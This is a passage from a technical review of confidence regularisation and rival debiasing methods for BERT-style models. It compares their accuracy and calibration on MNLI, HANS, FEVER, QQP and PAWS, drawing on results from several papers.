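| Ordinary BERT | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 64.4 ± 0.6 |
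| Learned-mixin | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 60.4 ± 2.4 | 64.9 ± 1.6 |
| Product of experts | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | 65.5 ± 0.7 |
| Example reweighting | 85.5 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.4 | 66.2 ± 0.6 |

On this task, confidence regularisation was the only method that improved in-distribution accuracy. Its gain of 0.6 points was large compared with the spread between runs. Product of experts and learned-mixin both lost at least 2.5 points. Example reweighting, the simplest of the rival methods, lost only 0.3 points and had the best or joint best average on both challenge sets.

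The order of the methods on FEVER-Symmetric means little, though. The standard deviations only measure how much the score changes when the model is retrained. They leave out the uncertainty from the small test sets, which is a standard error of 1.8 points for an accuracy of about 60%. Testing every method on the same examples cancels part of that uncertainty, but probably not enough for a gap like the 1.2 points between confidence regularisation and product of experts on version 1 to be good evidence that one method is better.

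### How much of the gain comes from distillation

Utama and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of learning from a teacher's probabilities and of flattening those probabilities, again using MNLI and HANS.

| Training | MNLI development | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Self-distillation without flattening | 84.6 | 64.4 |
| Correct labels, weighted by the teacher's flattened probability | 84.7 | 65.3 |
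| Full method | 84.3 | 69.1 |

Self-distillation alone raised the HANS score by 3.3 points, about 40% of the full gain. This is surprising, because the teacher relies on the shortcut and the student in this version gets no information about which examples the shortcut solves. Utama and colleagues attribute the gain to the general regularising effect of distillation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The hidden weighting of examples that Furlanello and colleagues discussed could also explain it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

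The weighted version keeps the correct labels as targets but multiplies each example's loss by a weight. The weight is the teacher's probability for the correct label after flattening, divided by the total of these probabilities for the batch (the group of examples that the model processes together). With the teacher from the earlier example, which gives the correct label 0.95, an example with a β of 0.8 has a weight of 0.52 before the division, and one with a β of 0.2 has a weight of 0.90. The first example, which supports the shortcut, therefore counts a little more than half as much as the second. Under the reweighting of Clark and colleagues, it would count only a quarter as much. The weighted version is milder, which may be why MNLI accuracy did not suffer.

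These weights can be oddly low when the teacher is wrong. The overlapping pair from the earlier example, whose correct label is neutral, would get a weight of only 0.16, compared with 0.52 for the example that supports the shortcut. Yet the student needs to learn from pairs like the overlapping one. HANS accuracy still rose by 4.2 points.

Utama and colleagues present the weighted version as their method without distillation, but it isn't a perfect test of removing distillation because the weights still come from the teacher. Comparing self-distillation with the full method is cleaner because only the flattening differs. In that comparison, flattening adds 4.7 points on HANS and takes away 0.3 on MNLI. The full method may therefore match ordinary BERT on MNLI partly because distillation makes up for a small loss from flattening. This is only a possibility, since a difference of 0.3 is no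 bigger than the spread between runs of ordinary BERT.

The paper reports no standard deviations for the ablation. If the ablation's HANS scores are also averages of five runs and vary about as much as those in the main experiment, the gains of 3.3 and 4.7 points are far too large to be due to chance, but the 0.9-point difference between self-distillation and the weighted version could easily be due to chance.

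This complicates the comparison with product of experts, which used no teacher. Confidence regularisation might have lost some of its advantage on MNLI if product of experts had also learned from a teacher's probabilities, a combination Utama and colleagues did not try. The 3.3-point gain from plain self-distillation may also be specific to this set-up, since Cheng and colleagues found that distillation did little to improve challenge-set accuracy.

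### Later reruns

Five years later, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) reran confidence regularisation on BERT-base as a baseline for their own method in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*. They also averaged over five runs. Each pair of scores in the table lists ordinary BERT first, then confidence regularisation.

| Dataset | 2020 experiment | 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|
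| MNLI | 84.3 → 84.3 | 84.9 → 84.7 |
| HANS | 61.1 → 69.1 | 62.4 → 71.9 |
| FEVER | 85.8 → 86.4 | 88.4 → 87.1 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 57.9 → 60.5 (version 1), 64.4 → 66.2 (version 2) | 55.9 → 62.4 |

The main result held. The gain on HANS was even larger, at 9.5 points, and the loss of 0.2 points on MNLI was within the spread between runs. Product of experts again lost more on MNLI (83.8%) and reached 69.7% on HANS.

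On FEVER, in-distribution accuracy fell by 1.3 points in the rerun, whereas it rose by 0.6 points in the original experiment. The confidence-regularised students in the two experiments differ by only 0.7 points, while the ordinary BERT models differ by 2.6 points. The 2020 improvement on FEVER may therefore be partly due to a weaker baseline, and it would be unwise to expect the method to raise accuracy in general.

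Korakakis and colleagues also tested confidence regularisation on tasks that don't involve sentence pairs. On FDCL18, a set of tweets labelled for abusive language, it raised accuracy on the examples where shortcuts fail from 35.6% to 55.9%, but overall accuracy fell from 81.3% to 76.3%. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, accuracy on the examples where shortcuts fail rose from 63.5% to 67.2%, and overall accuracy fell from 85.2% to 84.2%. The method's main selling point in 2020 was that it preserved in-distribution accuracy, but the 5-point loss on FDCL18 shows that this depends heavily on the dataset. The extra training time was moderate, with confidence regularisation taking 7 hours on MNLI, compared with 4 for ordinary training and 6 for product of experts.

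The new method, InterpoLL, mixes the internal representations of examples that support a shortcut with those of examples that contradict it. It scored 75.6% on HANS and 84.6% on MNLI. Researchers have more reason to tune a method they propose than its competitors, so the ranking deserves some caution. Still, confidence regularisation was no longer the best method for BERT-base in 2025. In the same comparison, several older methods came within a point of confidence regularisation on HANS.

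Other recent papers list scores for confidence regularisation without rerunning it. *DBR* (2025), which proposes another training penalty against shortcuts, reports 67.7% on HANS, a figure from the follow-up paper by Utama and colleagues. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.1%, also from an earlier paper. Neither number is new evidence, so the lower one should not count as a failed replication.

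Scores from different papers are hard to compare, so a method's gain over the baseline in the same paper is more informative than its score. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary BERT scored only 52.4% on HANS and product of experts scored 63.8%, both averaged over three runs. This gain of 11.4 points is larger than the one Utama and colleagues found for product of experts, but the final score is more than 5 points lower.

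### Larger and generative models

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of confidence regularisation on a generative language model, or on any model much larger than BERT-base. Korakakis and colleagues trained eight larger models, including T5-3B (about 3 billion parameters) and two versions of GPT-2, but compared only ordinary training and InterpoLL on them.

The baselines of larger models suggest that they may have less to gain from confidence regularisation. With ordinary training, BERT-large (about 340 million parameters) scored 73.8% on HANS and T5-3B scored 78.9%, both above the 71.9% that BERT-base reached with confidence regularisation. InterpoLL's gain on HANS also shrank, from 13.2 points on BERT-base to 4.4 on BERT-large and 5.6 on T5-3B. Confidence regularisation might follow the same pattern, but this is a guess, because InterpoLL works quite differently.

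However, size alone does not remove the shortcut. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) tested large language models on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning. The models often gave the correct answer a low probability when a pair had high word overlap but "entailment" was wrong. The paper's remedy is to change the training data, so it does not show whether softened targets would help such models.

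## What happens to confidence and calibration

Confidence regularisation also improved BERT's calibration on ordinary MNLI data. Utama and colleagues measured the ECE on both of MNLI's development sets in their 2020 paper:

| Method | ECE, matched | ECE, mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Learned-mixin | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Product of experts | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Confidence regularisation | 5.4 | 5.6 |

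The student's calibration error is 40% lower than ordinary BERT's on matched pairs and 34% lower on mismatched pairs. Product of experts improves calibration a little, and learned-mixin makes it slightly worse. The table has no standard deviations, and the paper does not specify which of the two MNLI shortcuts these models were meant to resist.

Utama and colleagues also drew histograms of confidence. On matched MNLI pairs, the student trained against the hypothesis-only shortcut spreads its confidence more smoothly over the range than the other models do. On HANS subsequence pairs where the premise does not imply the hypothesis, the student is less confident, and its more confident answers are more likely to be correct, which would help anyone who wants to act only on confident answers. The paper gives no ECE for HANS, but ordinary BERT's must be very high on these pairs. BERT was right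 only 5.6% of the time, and with three labels its confidence is never below one third, so it was overconfident by at least 27 points on average.

### Why lower confidence improved calibration

The improvement on MNLI may seem odd because the targets are deliberately too low. With a β of 0.8, a teacher probability of 0.95 becomes a target of 0.52, yet BERT is probably right far more than 52% of the time on such pairs. A student that matched all its targets would be underconfident on many examples.

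Calibration can still improve because ordinary BERT starts out too confident. ECE is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and equals it if the model is overconfident in every confidence group. In that case, ordinary BERT's accuracy of 84.3% and ECE of 9.0 imply an average confidence of 93.3%. Lowering average confidence to 84.3% would close the gap with accuracy, and lowering it further would make the model underconfident overall.

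The published figures don't show whether the student passed that point, because an accuracy of about 84% and an ECE of 5.4 are compatible with any average confidence from about 79% to 90%.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from flattening. Utama and colleagues did not report the ECE of a student trained by self-distillation alone, and Zheng and Yang found that distillation does not always lower confidence. Utama and colleagues also did not compare their method with temperature scaling, a standard method that divides a trained model's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. This changes the model's confidence but none of its answers. Temperature scaling takes almost no extra computation, so anyone who only wants better calibration on ordinary data should probably try it first.

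### Underconfidence on examples the shortcut solves

The method can be expected to worsen calibration on ordinary examples that support the shortcut. It lowers the target confidence most for these examples, even though a classifier tends to get them right more often than others.

A hypothetical example shows how the ECE can miss this. Suppose an ordinary model and a student give the same answers to 100 ordinary test pairs. Both are right on 38 of the 40 pairs that support the shortcut and on 42 of the other 60.

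| | 40 shortcut-supporting pairs | 60 other pairs | All 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of both models | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary model's confidence | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.934 |
| Student's confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

All of the ordinary model's predictions fall into the confidence group from 0.9 to 1.0, so its ECE is the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, which is 13.4 points. The student's predictions also share one group, but there average confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Yet the student is underconfident by 15 points on the shortcut-supporting pairs and overconfident by 10 points on the others. When the error is measured separately for each kind of pair and weighted by the number of pairs, it is 13.4 for the ordinary model and 12.0 for the student, a much smaller improvement. On the shortcut-supporting pairs alone, the error rises from 2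 points for the ordinary model to 15 for the student.

Temperature scaling cannot fix both errors, because it moves the confidence of every prediction in the same direction, while the shortcut-supporting pairs need higher confidence and the others need lower. Using two temperatures would require knowing which new pairs support the shortcut, and that depends on their correct labels. The temperature could instead be chosen by whether the student's answer agrees with the bias-only model's, but Utama and colleagues did not try this.

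The errors cancel only when both kinds of pair have similar confidence. If the student's confidence were 0.60 on the shortcut-supporting pairs and 0.85 on the others, the two kinds would fall into separate groups and the ECE would be 23.0, worse than the ordinary model's. The measured ECE on MNLI is 5.4, so the student probably does not match its softest targets closely on a large share of the data. The underconfidence may be mild, limited to a small share of pairs, or partly cancelled by overconfidence on other pairs.

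This would be easy to measure. Development pairs have correct labels, so researchers can compute β for each one, then compute the ECE separately for pairs with high and low β. Utama and colleagues did not report this, nor any ECE for FEVER, QQP or the challenge sets. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) split the ECE into the parts due to overconfident and underconfident groups. That would show whether the student is too cautious overall, but both parts are 0 in the invented case, so it can't replace a split by β.

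### A low ECE does not rule out a shortcut

A model can rely entirely on a shortcut and still be perfectly calibrated on ordinary data. In the earlier illustration with 100 question pairs, a student that uses only word overlap and trains on hard labels gives "duplicate" a probability of 0.90 for every pair. It is right on 90 pairs, so its ECE is 0. With flattened targets, the same student gives "duplicate" a probability of 0.522, is still right on 90 pairs, and has an ECE of 37.8. Weakening the shortcut makes calibration worse here because the shortcut is right on 90% of these pairs, so 0.90 is the correct confidence.

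*The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) looked for this problem in five BERT-era models on eight text-classification datasets. It counted a prediction as driven by a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, which asks for the topic of a news item, 92% to 97% of predictions met this criterion, while the ECE was only about 1. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, BERT had the highest share of such predictions (67%, compared with 54% for BART) and the lowest ECE (11, compared with 22).

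Their measure defines shortcuts broadly, though. It counts "awesome" as a shortcut to predicting a positive review, although the word is legitimate evidence of sentiment. The pattern also varies between datasets. On a hate-speech dataset, the models relied on such words as heavily as on AG News, but their ECE was between 36 and 48. The results support the modest conclusion that a low ECE is not evidence against shortcut use. Bihani and Rayz also write that the ECE does not penalise correct but underconfident predictions, but under their own formula it does.

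A low ECE can also come from confidence that carries no information. If a model with 84% accuracy gave every answer a confidence of 0.84, its ECE would be 0, but nobody could use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) found something close to this in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*. Several standard methods for adjusting a large language model's confidence after training cut the ECE from above 40 to below 4, largely by moving all confidence scores towards the average accuracy. The histograms for HANS suggest that confidence regularisation avoids this problem, since the student's more confident answers there were more often correct.

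Calibration therefore needs testing on challenge sets as well. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) does this for Tev1-0.8B, a model with under a billion parameters. In one setting, the model had an ECE of 3.7 on 300 pairs from e-SNLI, another inference dataset, and 21.3 on 300 HANS pairs. On the HANS pairs, its average confidence was 87.6% and its accuracy was 66.3%. The gap between them equals the ECE, so the model was overconfident at essentially every level of confidence. Most of its HANS errors were on subsequence and constituent pairs where the premise does not imply the hypothesis.

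The audit also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On HANS, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Taking the same two measurements on a student trained with confidence regularisation would show whether the softer targets fix the overconfidence where it does the most harm.

### Calibrating the teacher

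The student learns from the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher's calibration may matter. Kim and colleagues trained two small image classifiers on CIFAR-100, each with 17 different teachers in turn. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the two students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for 68% and 56%. Softening the teacher's output with a temperature raised the students' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points in six teacher-student pairs with similar architectures.

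Kim and colleagues explain this by treating an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of calibrated probabilities and the hard label. A more overconfident teacher gives the hard label a larger share, and the student gains less from having a teacher. The correlation comes from one image dataset, and the teachers differed in more than calibration, but the temperature experiment supports the explanation.

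In confidence regularisation, an overconfident teacher also resists flattening, as in the earlier example where a β of 0.8 lowered 0.999 only to 0.70. Dividing the teacher's scores by a calibration temperature $T_0$ before the flattening step would give a total temperature of

$$T = \frac{T_0}{1-\beta}$$

With $T_0 = 2$, the target falls to 0.52. But the same $T_0$ also softens every other target, including those for examples with no shortcut, so the student could become more underconfident. A temperature chosen on held-out data may also be too high for the training examples, because the teacher is right more often on those. Utama and colleagues used the teacher's probabilities without calibrating them first.

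Zhao and colleagues build calibration into the teacher's training in MiMu (2025), their method for data with several unknown shortcuts. They call the teacher the "source model" and train it with the loss

$$L = \lambda_c \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2 - \sum_k y_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of label $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The second term is the ordinary loss. The first adds a penalty that is largest for confident mistakes, and $\lambda_c$ sets its strength. Both terms are lowest when the correct label gets a probability of 1, so this loss never pushes down the confidence of a correct answer, as a softened target does. It has no β and needs no bias-only model.

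A second model with the same architecture then learns from the source model's softened outputs and the correct labels. During this training, MiMu randomly masks 10% to 20% of the positions in the second model's attention weights and aligns the rest with the source model's, to keep the second model from fixating on a few words. Finally, MiMu recalibrates the second model's output for each label.

MiMu scored 70.7% on HANS, compared with 61.5% for ordinary BERT. When Zhao and colleagues removed the source model's calibration penalty, the score fell to 68.8%, but accuracy on matched MNLI pairs rose from 83.2% to 84.1%. The penalty seems to improve accuracy on the challenge set and lower it slightly on ordinary data, although the paper gives no standard deviations for these scores.

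The paper also plots the ECE during training on MNLI and HANS. On MNLI, both of MiMu's models are better calibrated than ordinary BERT, and the source model is best. On HANS, the ECE of all the models goes up and down between training passes, but the second model's is generally lowest. The plots don't include confidence regularisation, so they don't show whether it or MiMu is better calibrated when the shortcut fails.

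Zhao and colleagues chose their penalty partly because Müller and colleagues had found that label smoothing harms distillation. They call label smoothing "confidence regularization", but their objection does not apply directly to the method of Utama and colleagues. In that method, the teacher trains on unsmoothed labels, and the later flattening preserves the relative sizes of the log-odds between labels. When β is close to 1, however, these log-odds become so small that the student can learn little from them.

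Wang and colleagues used soft targets to improve calibration without considering shortcuts. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model, rated texts for qualities such as politeness and stated its confidence in each rating. The soft targets assigned that confidence to the chosen rating as its probability and divided the remainder among the other ratings. A BERT model trained on these targets had an average ECE of 22.8 over nine datasets, which is still poor but much lower than the 40.3 for GPT-5-nano's stated confidence. The comparison doesn't include a BERT model trained on hard labels, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the soft targets.

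### Calibrating the bias-only model

The bias-only model's probabilities also matter, because they determine β. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied this for product of experts, learned-mixin and two related methods. Apart from learned-mixin, these methods aim to divide the shortcut's contribution out of the prediction. If the bias-only model overestimates that contribution, they remove too much.

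Two proven results apply when there are two equally common labels. The first is that once the bias-only model's calibration error exceeds a certain threshold, a larger error means the debiased model follows the task's true rule less often. The second is that the debiased model departs from the best answer on in-distribution data exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than the full input justifies. For example, the full input might make "duplicate" 80% likely while the bias-only model gives it 90%. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 for "duplicate" and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for "non-duplicate", so the debiased model switches to the less likely answer.

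The bias-only models that Xiong and colleagues tested were miscalibrated. The word-overlap model for MNLI scored 9.8 on a version of the ECE that treats each label separately, the claim-only model for FEVER scored 7.1, and the hypothesis-only model for MNLI scored 3.0. The overlap model was overconfident and the hypothesis-only model was underconfident. They then recalibrated all three models in two ways before using them to train BERT. The table shows the results for product of experts, averaged over five runs.

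| Bias-only model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recalibrated | 82.8 ± 0.4 | 68.1 ± 3.4 | 62.0 ± 1.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 83.9 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 2.8 | 63.3 ± 0.9 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 84.1 ± 0.3 | 70.7 ± 1.5 | 65.9 ± 1.1 |

Dirichlet calibration adjusts each label's probability with a fitted linear transformation. It also made the bias-only models more accurate, so its gains are not due only to calibration. Temperature scaling changes only the models' confidence, so it is a cleaner test of calibration's effect. It raised MNLI accuracy by 1.1 points, well beyond the spread between runs, but its 1-point gain on HANS could easily be chance. But recalibration slightly lowered MNLI accuracy when the shortcut was hypothesis-only, as the second theorem would predict for an underconfident model. It also lowered learned-mixin's scores on HANS.

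The case for confidence regularisation over product of experts rested mainly on MNLI accuracy, and these results weaken it. With a recalibrated overlap model, product of experts came within 0.1 points of the same study's ordinary BERT (84.2%) on MNLI and still gained more than 9 points on HANS.

Xiong and colleagues did not test confidence regularisation, and their theorems do not cover it, because flattening a teacher's output is different from dividing out the shortcut. The earlier illustration with 100 question pairs gives some idea of the effect of a miscalibrated β. In that illustration, the bias-only model was calibrated and gave "duplicate" a probability of 0.90. The table shows, in log-odds, how strongly overlap alone would count towards "duplicate" after training if that probability were too low or too high. The teacher is again always right, and ordinary training gives 2.20.

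| Bias-only probability of "duplicate" | Confidence regularisation | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (underconfident) | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| 0.90 (calibrated) | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 (overconfident) | −0.15 | −2.40 |

Confidence regularisation is much less sensitive to the error in this case than product of experts, which turns an overconfident bias-only model into strong evidence against "duplicate". Flattening can't go beyond an even split between the labels, so the student barely overcorrects. But an overconfident β still lowers the targets for the 90 duplicates from 0.573 to 0.507, so they hardly indicate which answer is right. An underconfident β leaves the shortcut with more than a quarter of its original strength.

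If Utama and colleagues' hypothesis-only model was also underconfident, the targets would have been too sharp, which might partly explain why their student gained only about 1.5 points on MNLI-hard. Recalibrating β and retraining the student would test this. In a different method, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) calibrates a model that relies on shortcuts before using it to find and suppress those shortcuts.

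## The accuracy cost when most training examples support the shortcut

The 2020 paper also tested confidence regularisation on question pairs, where the method did lose accuracy on ordinary data. Utama and colleagues trained the models on QQP and tested them on its challenge set, PAWS. They attribute the loss to QQP, because word overlap alone solves most of its training examples.

### Results on question pairs

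The bias-only model used the same hand-made overlap features as in the HANS experiment. The table gives accuracy for each label, averaged over five runs. The standard deviations are at most 0.7 points on QQP, and range from 0.3 points for ordinary BERT to 4.3 for learned-mixin on PAWS.

| Method | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
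| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Ordinary BERT classifies almost every PAWS pair as a duplicate. Confidence regularisation doubles the accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates, but the student still gets four out of five wrong. It also loses 5.9 points of accuracy on PAWS duplicates, 3.4 on QQP duplicates and 1.0 on QQP non-duplicates. Product of experts and learned-mixin reach about 50% on PAWS non-duplicates but fall to about 70% on PAWS duplicates. On QQP duplicates they lose 7.6 and 10.9 points respectively.

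Utama and colleagues describe their result as a balance point, beyond which the student could improve on non-duplicates only by getting more duplicates wrong. The table doesn't establish this, because the student had already lost accuracy on duplicates and the method has no setting they could have varied to find such a point.

Confidence regularisation compares less favourably on overall accuracy. A later revision of *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) combined the two labels for ordinary BERT and confidence regularisation. The other two rows below use the same conversion for the rival methods.

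| Method | QQP, overall | PAWS, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 91.0 | 34.3 |
| Learned-mixin | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| Product of experts | 88.8 | 55.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | 89.1 | 39.8 |

Product of experts loses only 0.3 points more on QQP than confidence regularisation, and it gains almost four times as much on PAWS. The conversion assumes that about 37% of the QQP pairs are duplicates, as the figures of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues imply. If half were duplicates, confidence regularisation would lose 2.2 points and product of experts 3.3. Even then, confidence regularisation's 1.1-point advantage on QQP would be small next to product of experts' advantage on PAWS.

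### Better reading or fewer "duplicate" answers

A model can score higher on PAWS just by answering "duplicate" less often. About 72% of the pairs in this test are non-duplicates, so a model that never answered "duplicate" would beat every method in the table.

The two accuracies for each method allow a rough check. Suppose that a model's scores for duplicates and for non-duplicates each follow a bell curve, and that both curves have the same spread. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is then

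$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{dup}}) + \Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{non}})$$

where $a_{\text{dup}}$ and $a_{\text{non}}$ are the accuracies on the two labels and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart has a $d'$ of 0, however often it answers "duplicate".

| Method | $d'$ on QQP | $d'$ on PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 2.64 | 0.57 |
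| Learned-mixin | 2.15 | 0.56 |
| Product of experts | 2.39 | 0.55 |
| Confidence regularisation | 2.41 | 0.49 |

On PAWS, all four models are about equally bad at separating duplicates from non-duplicates. The large differences in accuracy could therefore come almost entirely from how readily each model answers "duplicate", in which case none of the three methods taught BERT much about word order. This conclusion depends on the bell-curve assumption, and confirming it would require the models' individual scores.

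Two other papers provide some independent support. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), who introduced the dataset in *PAWS*, measured how well ordinary BERT ranks duplicates above non-duplicates. It scored 35.1% on a measure where a random order would score about 30%. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT could tell entailment from non-entailment on HANS, but only if it had to be extremely confident before answering "entailment". Moving the confidence threshold is much simpler than retraining, so it would have made a useful baseline here.

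On QQP, the confidence-regularised student became less accurate on both duplicates and non-duplicates. If it had only become less likely to answer "duplicate", it would have done better on non-duplicates, as the product-of-experts model did. The student's $d'$ fell by about as much as the product-of-experts model's.

### Too many flat targets

Utama and colleagues traced the drop in accuracy on QQP to the distribution of β. A model that uses only the overlap features classifies almost 80% of the QQP training examples correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. β is above 0.8 on 53% of the examples, so the method strongly flattens more than half of the targets. On MNLI, the same kind of bias-only model gives a β above 0.8 on only 12% of the examples.

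Part of that contrast comes from the number of labels. QQP has two and MNLI has three, so a bias-only model that assigns equal probability to every label gives a β of 0.5 on QQP but only 0.33 on MNLI. Word overlap is also poor at distinguishing neutral MNLI pairs from contradictions, which keeps β low on many pairs that are not entailments. On QQP, the features only have to separate pairs that share many words from pairs that share few.

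The next table shows what happens to a correct teacher's probability on a two-label task.

| β | Teacher gives 0.95 | Teacher gives 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

According to Utama and colleagues, most of the targets on QQP are close to uniform and may give the student too little signal to reach full accuracy. The 53% figure isn't quite enough to prove this, since a target of 0.71 is still some way from an even split. But they also report that the bias-only model is very confident on a large portion of the examples, and the lower rows of the table apply to those.

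A flat target teaches the student little. A student that starts at 50% can lower its loss on an example by up to 0.693 with a hard label, but by only about 0.011 with a target of 0.57, roughly a sixty-fifth as much. The flat target still favours the correct label, but the student's loss is barely higher if it ignores the example. At high β, confidence regularisation therefore loses much of its claimed advantage over methods that discount these examples, because it also provides little training signal from them.

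It makes sense that duplicates suffer most. Overlap is real evidence on QQP: Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 pairs whose two questions contain exactly the same words, and 80% of them are duplicates. A model that relies less on overlap needs something better to recognise duplicates by, and flat targets do little to teach it. (A student that matched them would also be underconfident on many ordinary pairs.)

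This explanation is plausible, but Utama and colleagues did not test it directly. They could have capped β, for instance, to limit how flat the targets became, and checked whether accuracy on QQP recovered. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues point out that QQP also has noisy labels, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy with their own method. A student that departs from a shortcut will sometimes give the right answer but be marked wrong because the label is incorrect.

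### Too few examples against the shortcut

Flat targets explain the loss on QQP better than they explain the small gain on PAWS. If overlap gives the right label for almost 80% of the training pairs, it fails on the other 20%, more than 70,000 pairs. The method barely flattens the targets of the pairs that overlap gets badly wrong, so the student should still have plenty of examples that contradict the shortcut.

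But hardly any of those pairs resemble PAWS. Many are probably duplicates that share few words, or non-duplicates that share many but not all. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found only 247 non-duplicates in QQP whose questions consist of exactly the same words. In MNLI they counted 727 pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut in a comparable way, more than the 261 that McCoy and colleagues found, presumably because the two groups matched words differently.

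These few pairs have a large effect on PAWS accuracy. Tu and colleagues trained a BERT model on QQP together with several related datasets, and it scored 45.9% on PAWS. When they removed 228 non-duplicates with complete overlap from QQP, the score fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Accuracy on QQP was 91.3% in all three cases, so testing on QQP alone would not have detected the difference.

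PAWS also takes more examples to learn than HANS. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each set. Every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, which is built from a handful of templates, but the models struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with all the examples. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar. Models therefore need more counterexamples for PAWS than for HANS, but QQP provides fewer than MNLI. Using a larger model helped little on PAWS, where RoBERTa-large beat BERT-base by only about 3 points, compared with almost 15 on HANS.

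The teacher's own errors add to the problem. Tu and colleagues found that when BERT was trained on MNLI, the loss on high-overlap non-entailment pairs took more than 15 passes over the data to get close to zero, while accuracy on ordinary data levelled off after about three. A teacher trained for only a few passes has probably not fitted many of its counterexamples. If the same holds on QQP, the teacher still classifies some of those 247 pairs as duplicates, and because β is low for those pairs, the student is trained on the wrong answer with almost no flattening.

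Later work on other methods had similar problems on QQP. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) retrained BERT-base with a loss that gives less weight to examples a very small BERT model can solve. QQP accuracy fell from 92.1% to 88.8%. Accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates rose only from 23.4% to 27.2%, and overall PAWS accuracy fell slightly. Their ordinary BERT scored higher on PAWS non-duplicates than the confidence-regularised student of 2020 (19.8%), so PAWS scores from different papers are hardly comparable.

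Yet QQP may contain more useful information than these results suggest. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT on all of QQP, then again on about 71,000 examples that a simple word-based classifier had either never learned or learned and then forgotten. Accuracy on QQP fell from 90.9% to 89.0%, about the same loss as with confidence regularisation, but accuracy on PAWS rose from 34.5% to 48.8%. PAWS accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and part of the gain may again come from the model answering "non-duplicate" more often. The method needed no new data and no hand-made overlap features. Utama and colleagues also dropped the hand-made features in their follow-up work on QQP.

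### Adding PAWS examples to the training data

Utama and colleagues then supplied the missing examples by adding PAWS pairs to QQP in steps, starting with 100. They set aside 2,500 pairs for training and about 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues had produced the pairs mostly by swapping words in real questions, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Five people judged each pair, and a pair stayed in the dataset only if at least four agreed.

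As the number of PAWS pairs grew, ordinary BERT slowly got better at the non-duplicates and slightly worse at the duplicates. With all 2,500 pairs, it scored 71.63% on the PAWS test pairs, while the confidence-regularised student scored 77.05%. About 69% of the pairs in the full dataset are non-duplicates. If the test split has the same share, a model that always answers "non-duplicate" would score less than 3 points below ordinary BERT and about 8 points below the confidence-regularised student.

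The added pairs make up less than 1% of the training data, so they can only slightly lower the share of examples with a β above 0.8, which was 53%. Most of the targets therefore stayed as flat as before. The improvement on PAWS must come from the added counterexamples, and the shortage of counterexamples seems to explain the poor PAWS result better than the flat targets do. It is less clear whether the loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs also shrank, because Utama and colleagues plot the QQP accuracy but give no figures for it.

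The experiment is also weaker evidence against product of experts than it may seem. Utama and colleagues report that product of experts reached 93% on non-duplicates while reducing duplicate accuracy "up to 40%", but they don't give its overall score. If the phrase means that duplicate accuracy fell to 40%, the overall score would be

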